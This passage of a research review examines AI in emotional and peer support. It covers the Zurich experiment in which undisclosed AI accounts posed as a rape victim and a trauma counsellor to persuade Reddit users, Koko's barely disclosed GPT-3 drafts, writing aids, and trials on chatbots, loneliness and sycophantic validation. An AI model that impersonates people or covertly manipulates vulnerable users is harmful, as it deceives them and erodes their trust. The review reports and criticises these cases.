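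The best-documented case of undisclosed AI use comes from r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes three versions of the AI. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from their earlier posts. The researchers trained the third on past comments that had changed people's minds, so that it would match the community's style. For each reply, the system generated 16 drafts and a model selected the best, which a researcher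 then checked for harmful content.

On r/changemyview, posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Personalised AI comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time and AI comments based only on the post 17 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human comments. The AI version trained to match the community earned one only 9 per cent of the time, so sounding more like members didn't make it more persuasive. These rates cover 478 of the 1,061 posts because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted.

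A delta doesn't measure comfort, so the result is weak evidence about emotional support. The invented identities are more relevant. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Abuse survivors often respond to someone else's disclosure with their own, so an invented survivor could lead a real one to confide in an account with no survivor behind it.

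The researchers report that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. Some users may have suspected it without saying so, but the accounts blended in well enough to operate for months.

The subreddit's moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran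 a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* notes that Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

### Bans and disclosure rules

Subreddits set their own rules on AI. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that some creative communities ban AI-generated content, some allow it under certain conditions, some exist specifically for it, and some have no explicit rule. Rules also differ among communities where people discuss personal matters. r/changemyview bans AI comments, while r/suboxone, one of the five subreddits in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, encourages members in its rules to disclose their use of AI.

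A ban on AI-written comments is clear, but moderators cannot reliably identify short ones. The ban may also penalise people who use AI only to improve their own wording. Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and members have a reason not to disclose AI use because an AI label can make readers value a message less.

Mittal and colleagues consider blanket bans and compulsory disclosure too rigid. They suggest tags that discourage AI replies to particular posts, such as requests for lived experience or posts that involve a high risk of harm. A support seeker could then make clear that they want replies only from people, though members would still have to respect the tag.

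Communities could also ban made-up personal experiences, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A moderator of r/changemyview made a similar argument, telling Retraction Watch that the Zurich accounts had broken Reddit's existing rule against deceptive impersonation. A ban on made-up experiences would let members use AI to fix their spelling but not to claim a recovery that never happened. It would be hard to enforce where members use pseudonyms, because moderators can rarely check whether a human member's story is true either.

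## Trials of AI as a writing aid for peer supporters

Many people who would like to answer a post never do. Eight of the 15 people who tried Kim and colleagues' writing tool, PeerPen, described themselves mainly as observers in mental-health communities and said they held back because they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies. One said, "I'm scared that I'm gonna say the wrong thing."

Posts can go unanswered even when a platform has willing volunteers. Most volunteers who reply have had no training. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that practice alone doesn't make supporters more empathetic, and that they may become less so as they tire. Training millions of volunteers in person is impractical, but software could help each of them as they write.

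AI writing aids can draft a whole reply or suggest edits to the supporter's own words. A draft helps supporters who can't get started, but they can send it without thinking much about the person who posted. Edits work best when the supporter has already decided what to say.

### HAILEY and the supporter's own words

Sharma and colleagues tested the second approach with HAILEY, a tool that suggests edits to a supporter's draft reply. In their example, someone posts that their job is becoming more stressful every day, and a supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" The supporter can accept, reword or ignore each suggestion.

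The researchers recruited 300 TalkLife users between April and September 2021 and randomly assigned them to write with or without HAILEY. The final groups had 139 and 161 members. Everyone got brief training in empathy and then answered ten old TalkLife posts on a separate site. The researchers had filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm.

Software scored each reply's empathy from 0 to 6, with up to two points each for expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the person's feelings, and asking about them. Fifty other TalkLife users also compared the empathy of pairs of replies to the same post, one written with HAILEY and one without.

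| Supporters | Score without HAILEY | Score with HAILEY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.48 | 1.77 | 19.6% |
| Those who found writing replies difficult | 1.25 | 1.74 | 38.9% |
| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 | 11.9% |

The overall gain was 0.29 points on a six-point scale, and even with help the average reply scored below 2. The software's scores may also favour HAILEY, because the researchers had trained the underlying model to raise empathy on the same kind of scale. The TalkLife users preferred the reply written with HAILEY in 47 per cent of pairs and the other reply in 37 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. Leaving out the ties, HAILEY had a modest advantage, winning about 56 per cent of the time.

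People who struggled with writing gained most, and with HAILEY they scored almost as well as everyone else. However, the researchers asked about difficulty only after people had written their replies, so using HAILEY could have affected the answers. The evidence on prior experience is firmer because they asked about it beforehand. People with no experience of online peer support gained 33.7 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the rest.

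Two other comparisons suggest that motivation also matters. Replies from the group without HAILEY scored 1.48, while the original TalkLife replies to the same posts scored 1.11. That difference is larger than HAILEY's effect and may be due to the training or to the kind of person who volunteers for a study. People who had HAILEY but never consulted it averaged 1.13, below the group that didn't have it. They probably put less effort into the task, so their low scores don't show that consulting HAILEY would have helped them.

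One participant complained that the suggestions "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". An aid like this can lead a supporter to claim experience they don't have. HAILEY used an adapted version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the size of its effect is only weak evidence of how current assistants would perform. But newer models may write false claims of shared experience more convincingly.

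### Koko's experiment with drafts

Koko is a nonprofit whose users respond to each other's problems anonymously through messaging apps such as Discord. In October 2022 it let helpers use replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Helpers could send, edit or discard the drafts.

Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the results of its trial in a January 2023 Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. He wrote that Koko had used AI on about 30,000 messages. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, Koko offered drafts for 30,000 posts and helpers accepted about half of them, so the number of AI-assisted replies may have been closer to 15,000.

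Morris reported that recipients rated these replies significantly higher than purely human ones (p < .001) and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. He gave no average ratings, and *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that he had no official data to share. With thousands of messages, even a trivial difference could produce a p-value this low. Helpers also chose when to use a draft, so the posts they answered with one may have differed from the rest.

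Recipients saw the notice "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". Koko Bot also guided users through the rest of the service, so many may not have realised that a language model had written the words. Helpers saw the draft after the line "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond", but Graber-Stiehl reports that they didn't know it came from GPT-3. Edwards notes in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko's Discord server promised to connect people with "real people who truly get you".

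Morris also wrote that the approach stopped working when "people" found out a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers and several news reports took this to mean that users had liked the messages until they learned about the AI. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris says that "people" meant himself and his team. If so, Koko's experiment is not evidence of the label effect, although writers often cite it that way. Recipients gave higher ratings to messages that carried a notice about the bot, whatever they took the notice to mean.

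Despite the good ratings, Koko withdrew the feature after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile", Morris told Gizmodo. He found the messages well written but formulaic, and thought he could recognise those that helpers had barely edited.

### The dispute over consent

Critics objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their informed consent or an ethics review. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender asks who is accountable if the AI makes a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that accountability to the helpers who chose to use it.

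Morris replied that users had agreed to Koko's terms, had learned about the bot when they joined and had seen the notice on each message. He said Koko collected no names, email addresses or other identifying details, and that a university would have classed the study as exempt. He also said Koko monitored the responses and always directed users at higher risk to crisis lines.

Koko probably had no legal duty to seek a review. US rules on research with human subjects mainly cover federally funded work and products that need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and Koko said it had received no federal money. But it may still have treated people unfairly. Helpers could choose whether to use AI, but recipients could avoid it only by not reading the reply, which is a poor choice to give someone who has just asked strangers for help.

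Koko later accepted part of the criticism. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) says its clinical advisory board would discuss ethics approval for future work, and Morris said he was looking for an outside body to review product changes.

### Who is the author?

PeerPen can draft a reply or suggest edits, so Kim and colleagues could ask the same people about both. The 15 participants replied to four or five real posts on a copy of Reddit's interface during interviews of about an hour. Several said they would be more willing to reply with such a tool. Some also learned from its suggestions, for example to ask the poster a question instead of only making statements.

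Participants' sense of authorship depended on whether they or PeerPen wrote first. Those who wrote a reply and then chose among PeerPen's edits tended to describe a collaboration. Two who started from an AI draft felt they were cleaning up the AI's work, and one of them said he would rather write something first and have PeerPen improve it. Another participant rejected PeerPen's wording altogether because it didn't sound like her or say what she would have said, and she found editing to be extra work.

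Supporters who reply faster may also think less about the person they are replying to. One participant worried that PeerPen removed the need to ask, "How would I want to be treated in this situation?" Another pointed out that someone might send a draft without reading it properly, and that the draft might answer terrible news with "I'm really glad to hear that."

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) watched 12 trained supporters in Singapore chat with a distressed client simulated by GPT-4o. After each message from the client, the supporters saw three suggested replies. Nine used suggestions, usually changing or combining them. They sent a suggestion unchanged only six times. Some complained that suggestions arrived after they had replied, or that the suggestions offered strong reassurance before they had built any rapport with the client.

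Six mental-health professionals then reviewed the recordings. They preferred replies in which supporters had adapted a suggestion to the conversation over replies copied directly. But they found that supporters often gave advice too early and sometimes missed signs of distress, such as the client's wish to "escape from all these". Suggested replies were on screen throughout, so better wording alone may not help a supporter notice what matters. However, the professionals judged by clinical standards, which peers don't always share.

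### Authorship spillover

PeerPen's participants expected AI to affect replies that people write without it. If members know that others use a writing aid, they may wonder whether any reply is really from a person. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover.

When the man behind the library reads "It was shame, not laziness", he is comforted partly because a stranger has read his post and taken the time to answer. Suppose one reply in five comes from AI and he can't tell which. He now has reason to doubt every reply, including those written by people, and a well-phrased one may look more suspicious than a clumsy one. Supporters who get less credit for their effort may stop replying or start using AI too, which would give readers more reason for doubt. One moderator in the study thought a suicidal person who discovered a reply came from AI might feel worse than if nobody had answered.

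Better AI text wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse by being harder to recognise. Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms record whether AI wrote a reply, revised it or only helped slightly, and let seekers say whether they want AI-assisted replies. But a platform can't record AI's role in text that members paste in from another app.

Spillover is so far mainly a prediction, because the participants were imagining how a community would react and none was receiving support through PeerPen. They may also have been more favourable to AI than most members, since several communities refused to let the researchers recruit there.

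Shout is a British text line where volunteers answer people in distress. It doesn't use AI to conduct conversations, but Mental Health Innovations' *Case study 2 roboticism* reports that complaints about "robotic" conversations spiked around the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022. People who complained often mentioned pre-written messages, so they may have been reacting to volunteers' stock phrases. ChatGPT may have made such phrases more noticeable or given people a new explanation for them. In Singapore, one of the professionals similarly found a supporter's tone so scripted that he wondered whether a human was writing.

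### Groups made up of AI agents

A developer could also imitate a support group using only AI. In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a distressing problem with either one or two AI agents, which were clearly artificial. On a seven-point scale, people rated how much the conversation had helped at 5.39 with two agents and 4.83 with one. They also felt more connected to the agents when there were two, which seemed to account for the difference.

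The result is less certain than its p-value of 0.006 implies. Most of the 140 people in the analysis had two conversations, and the main test treats all 262 conversations as independent, even though the same person is likely to give similar ratings. The advantage also may not be stable. In the second and third experiments, the same two-agent arrangement scored 4.91 and 4.82, about the same as the single agent in the first. These experiments used different samples, and neither included a single agent for comparison.

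Adding a third or fourth agent made no significant difference. Pairs in which one agent offered comfort and the other offered information scored somewhat higher than pairs in which both offered the same kind of support, but the overall test of these combinations was not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

Hu and colleagues note that people find it harder to dismiss the view of a group than that of one person. Giving a group's view more weight makes sense when several peers have each reached it from their own experience. In the first experiment, however, one request to one model produced both agents' messages, so the agents did not reach their views independently. If the model was sycophantic, a user could hear the same bad advice twice and find it more convincing.

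### Training supporters instead

Supporters can also use AI to practise before they talk to anyone in distress, then write their own replies, which avoids any doubt about authorship. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, either with or without AI feedback. Those who got feedback became better at reflecting what the patient said and asking questions, while those who only practised did not. The practice-only group's empathy also declined, so practising with a simulated patient alone may reinforce bad habits.

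Some working services already use simulations. Lines for Life's *The Human Touch* describes how the Oregon crisis service trains its call counsellors with AI characters such as Finley, whose disappointment at work leads to suicidal thoughts. 7 Cups uses AI to train new listeners and to suggest responses.

### Do seekers benefit?

None of these studies shows that a writing aid improves the well-being of people who seek support. In the HAILEY trial, the people who had written the posts didn't rate the new replies. Sharma and colleagues justify measuring empathy in the text by citing research that links therapists' empathy to better outcomes, but a therapist who understands a patient does more than write empathetic sentences. Koko collected ratings from recipients, but these don't show whether recipients were better off the next day.

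A better trial would take place on a working platform, where researchers would tell seekers how supporters wrote their replies and ask them some weeks later how they were. Services can collect such feedback on a large scale. *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale* (Piwek, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of texters who left feedback said their conversation had helped, though those who leave feedback may not be typical.

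If researchers gave the aid to only some supporters in a community, seekers might doubt that a person wrote even the purely human replies. The comparison group would then do worse, making the aid look better than it was. To avoid this, researchers could randomise whole communities. They should also count how many posts get any answer, because an aid that encourages nervous volunteers to reply could help seekers even if replies written with it score no higher than those written without it.

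## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Trials that last weeks can test whether confiding in an AI leaves people less lonely a month later, while a five-minute conversation can only show whether they like doing it. The result depends on what the researchers compare the AI with. A chatbot may appear to help when compared with a waiting list but show no benefit over talking to another person. Most of these trials measure loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks how often people feel left out, lack companionship or have nobody to turn to.

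### Compared with another person

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran the trial that comes closest to comparing AI with peer support (published in 2026). They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-semester student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Sam was instructed to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). The students completed the loneliness scale before the trial and on day 15, and a short survey every day. The researchers registered the design in advance (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*).

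Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who texted Sam ended the trial about as lonely as those who kept a journal. Since the journal group didn't improve, the peer group's gain probably didn't come from settling in at university or from a daily routine. Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) reports that students averaged eight to ten messages a day with either kind of partner, so the amount of contact doesn't explain the gain either.

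Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but these daily improvements in mood didn't make them less lonely over time. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain the result.

Li's explanation is that students could get support from Sam but had no chance to give any. They expressed far less empathy in their messages to Sam than other students did in messages to a human partner. Li argues that people feel they matter when they both give and receive care. This fits what forum members say about the benefits of helping others, and the theory that relationships grow through reciprocity.

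The trial doesn't test this explanation directly, because the researchers didn't vary whether students could give support. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or a coffee, and a third of the students in the peer group swapped contact details at the end. The prospect of a friend on campus may have helped them as much as the chance to give support. Researchers could separate the two effects by pairing some students with a peer who only listens, and others with someone at a distant university.

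The comparison also favoured the human partners in some ways. Each pair met briefly in the laboratory before texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, and forgetting them would have made it a poor friend. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many opportunities to meet people. She thinks AI companions could be more useful to isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

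### Compared with another pastime

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play solitary word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. They also completed four surveys, which covered loneliness and included a "social health" scale about friendships, belonging and how people spend their time.

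Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

The one difference between the groups was how strongly they said they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After one and two weeks, Replika users averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano call what the scale measures a desire to connect with others, which sounds healthy, but people might give the same answers because they feel an unmet need.

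People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their scores on the social health scale didn't reflect this. They may have noticed something the scale misses, or they may have credited the chatbot with changes that didn't happen.

Four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, compared with 62 per cent of those who had played word games. This suggests that people paid by researchers to try a companion chatbot don't readily make a habit of it, but it is much weaker evidence about people who download one because they are lonely.

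In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to use a general-purpose chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to enjoy other people's company more.

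Other trials have found clearer effects, but in opposite directions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that people who chatted with an AI companion every day for a week felt less lonely than a control group that did not. In the four-week French trial that Osmonbekov describes, people who talked to chatbots ended up lonelier than the control group.

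In De Freitas's trial, 23 per cent of the chatbot group left before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the control group. If the people who found the chatbot useless were the most likely to leave, the results would make it look better than it was. To address this, the researchers matched people from the two groups on demographics and repeated the analysis with the dropouts included. But matching on age or gender can't correct for how much someone disliked the chatbot.

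### When everyone talks to an AI

The trial by MIT and OpenAI has a large sample but no control group that went without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked) and mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

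The revised version of the paper, from October 2025, reports that none of the assigned topics or modes had a significant effect on these outcomes. News coverage often relies on the first version, from March 2025, which emphasised some differences between conditions.

The trial's best-known result is that people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But the researchers assigned only topics and modes, and participants chose how long to continue beyond the daily five minutes, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the correlations were also small, with standardised coefficients no larger than 0.06 in either direction.

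Guingrich and Graziano also report that participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. Without a group that didn't use ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but excluded some from the analysis, including those who missed too many daily tasks or sent too few messages. The results therefore describe only people who kept talking to a chatbot for a month.

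### A shift in whom people would confide in

Shi and colleagues used the same 981 people for their fourth study. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
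|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's initial answers, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and the odds of choosing a human were about 44 per cent lower. Using ChatGPT every day wasn't enough to change people's preferences, which barely moved among those who discussed non-personal topics. In the group that could discuss anything, the share who would choose an AI rose by 9.5 percentage points, even though only about 10 per cent of conversations were mainly about emotional support.

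These comparisons are less reliable than random assignment would normally make them. The personal and non-personal groups already differed in preference by 11 points at the start, which would rarely happen by chance in groups of over 300. This may be because the researchers removed so many people after assigning them to groups. The adjustment accounts for this initial difference, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

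People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI afterwards, and an increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with roughly double the odds. This is another correlation, and people who share more problems also give a chatbot more feelings to validate. Still, it suggests how a sycophantic model could lead people to confide in it instead of a friend.

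Even in the personal group, 72 per cent of people would choose a human, and the group wasn't significantly lonelier than the others. Shi and colleagues asked only about preferences, so they don't know whether anyone told their friends less.

### How much warmth to build in

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its users. In a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, each person talked to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

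The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it produced a reply:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal internal activity, v is the pattern for relationship-seeking, and λ sets the dose. At λ = 1, the model joked, described emotions, claimed lived experience and treated the user as a friend. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses, to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK politics, and to use a model that could or couldn't access their earlier chats.

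Relationship-seeking models put people in a better mood than relationship-avoiding ones, by about 2.5 percentage points per conversation. In the first session, people also rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people came to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so.

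After a month, relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connectedness). The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is much stronger evidence of no meaningful difference than Guingrich and Graziano's result, because the interval is consistent only with very small effects.

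People nevertheless became more attached to the relationship-seeking models. They felt sadder when the conversations ended, relied on the models more and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment was strongest at about λ = 0.5, since people found the most relationship-seeking version less appealing. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, and that models were becoming more relationship-seeking.

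Kirk and colleagues were particularly concerned about people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they consider a warning sign of dependence. This described 23 per cent of participants. To compare groups, they used the number needed to harm, which is how many people must have a certain exposure for one more person to show the bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

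Here p₁ and p₀ are the proportions with the bad outcome in the exposed and comparison groups. The number needed to harm was 23 for relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was 11, a difference of about 9 points.

"Harm" may be too strong a word for this. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is different from being unable to cut back. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

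People who discussed emotional matters with the AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who discussed emotional matters every day did no better or worse than this group, while those who discussed politics did better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations do not harm people directly but take up time they could spend on something more beneficial. However, people were not randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them, so the two samples may have differed from the start. The estimated gain from discussing politics (0.09) is also unusually close to the bottom of its confidence interval (0.08 to 0.25), so one of these figures may be wrong.

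### Giving AI up

Most control groups in these trials could keep using AI for other purposes, and many participants probably did. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a control, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

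The researchers compared how much each group changed:

effect = (change in the two-week group) − (change in the one-day group)

Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028), a small effect. People who gave it up also saw more people in person and felt that they had more social support. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations, although fewer people answered that survey.

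This is evidence that AI use displaces social contact, but not mainly that it replaces confidants. Eighty-four per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. In written comments, some people said they had asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. Such requests may lead to conversations in which people disclose personal problems, such as losing a job.

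The effect of giving up AI did not depend on how much time people normally spent with it each day, which is surprising if AI makes people lonelier by taking up their time. But people who had used ChatGPT for longer overall benefited more from giving it up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines, so stopping changes more of their day.

Participants knew what they were giving up and may have made a special effort to see people. All of them were willing to go without AI for $40 a week, an offer that people who depend on a chatbot for comfort might refuse. About 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this.

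### Chatbots built for treatment

Chatbots designed to treat a specific problem have had more encouraging results. The best-known trial tested Therabot, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written with experts' help. In 2025 they reported on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

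Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points for those using Therabot and 2.6 for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot, and the advantage remained at eight weeks. Staff read the messages and could step in if someone was at risk, which doesn't happen when people confide in an ordinary chatbot.

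A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing yet and may put off seeking help elsewhere. The trial therefore shows that Therabot under supervision was better than waiting, but not that it was better than a peer, a therapist or a general-purpose chatbot.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about their breakup reduced their distress, with a follow-up seven days later. Sixty-two per cent of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19 per cent of a control group that only answered survey questions. This fits Nils and Rimé's finding that rethinking an experience helps people recover more than sympathy does. However, the control group had no conversation, so the benefit could have come from talking rather than rethinking.

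General well-being can also improve. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion did better emotionally than students who weren't assigned the app.

Developers can also build chatbots around peers' experience. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes RecoveryTeller, a chatbot that plays someone who has recovered from an eating disorder. Twenty-six people in recovery used RecoveryTeller and WellnessBot, a chatbot with a neutral persona, over ten-day periods. Use of WellnessBot declined significantly among 12 people, compared with 6 for RecoveryTeller. Participants were more likely to say that WellnessBot gave them informational support, and they did not clearly prefer either chatbot. A persona that claims to have recovered may hold people's attention, but this small study can't show whether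 it helps them recover.

### Why the results disagree

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 2 weeks | A peer or a journal | Less loneliness with the peer only |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 1 week | No chatbot | Less loneliness with the chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other topics and modes | No significant difference in loneliness or dependence |
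| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | Better mood and more attachment, but no better health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Less loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| Therabot | 4 weeks | A waiting list | Fewer symptoms with the chatbot |

Some of these results don't conflict, because a chatbot can be better than nothing and still be worse than a fellow student. In the single-session experiments that Stanford Social Innovation Review describes, De Freitas's team found that an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a person, and more than YouTube, video games or social media. Li's trial suggests that the chatbot may not remain as effective as a person once people have had two weeks to get to know each other.

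The timing of the questions also matters. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness before and after each conversation, while Li's team measured it at the beginning and end of two weeks. Sam lifted students' moods each day but had not made them less lonely by day 15, so it would probably have seemed successful if the trial had measured only their feelings after each chat. The difference in timing may also explain why people in De Freitas's trial felt a larger drop in loneliness when they sent more messages, whereas Fang's heaviest users were lonelier. Someone may feel better after a long conversation and still be lonelier than most people.

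Therabot's participants had serious symptoms, which gave them more room to improve than Li's students, most of whom were only mildly lonely. That can't fully explain why Sam didn't reduce loneliness, because students who started out much the same became less lonely when they texted a peer. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a person can become less depressed but remain lonely. Therabot's designers aimed to treat symptoms rather than provide a friend.

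A few weeks may also be too short to show some effects. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew as enjoyment faded, but their trial doesn't show what happens later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with people, but a prediction alone doesn't prove that the companion was the cause.

None of these trials gave people with a stigmatised problem a choice between an AI and someone who has had the same problem. Li's students shared the experience of starting university, but that isn't stigmatised, and they had already met their partners.

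## Surveys and long follow-ups of people who confide in AI

Surveys, company records and long follow-ups cover people who turned to AI on their own, often for much longer than a month, whereas in trials researchers give a chatbot to people who may never have wanted one.

### How many people do it

Estimates from 2026 of how many people confide in AI range from about 3 per cent to a third. Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study of adults who already use generative AI, and *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey of adolescents in England. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in four countries for a year. *Living with AI Companions*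 cites a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology.

| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 24 | Turning to AI for support, ever | 34% |
| The same people | Turning to AI for support in the past month | 27% |
| Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health | Nearly a third |
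| Adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia | Advice on life decisions, regular social conversation or companionship in the past four months | 26–30% |
| Adolescents in England | Mental health support from a chatbot | Nearly 3% |
| American teenagers | Any use of an AI companion | About three-quarters |

Much of the variation comes from how the questions are worded. If the man behind the library asked ChatGPT how to tell his wife that he lost his job, he would say yes to Folk and Dunn's question, because it includes advice on life decisions. He might say no to a question about mental health support, since he thinks of his problem as unemployment, and to one about AI companions.

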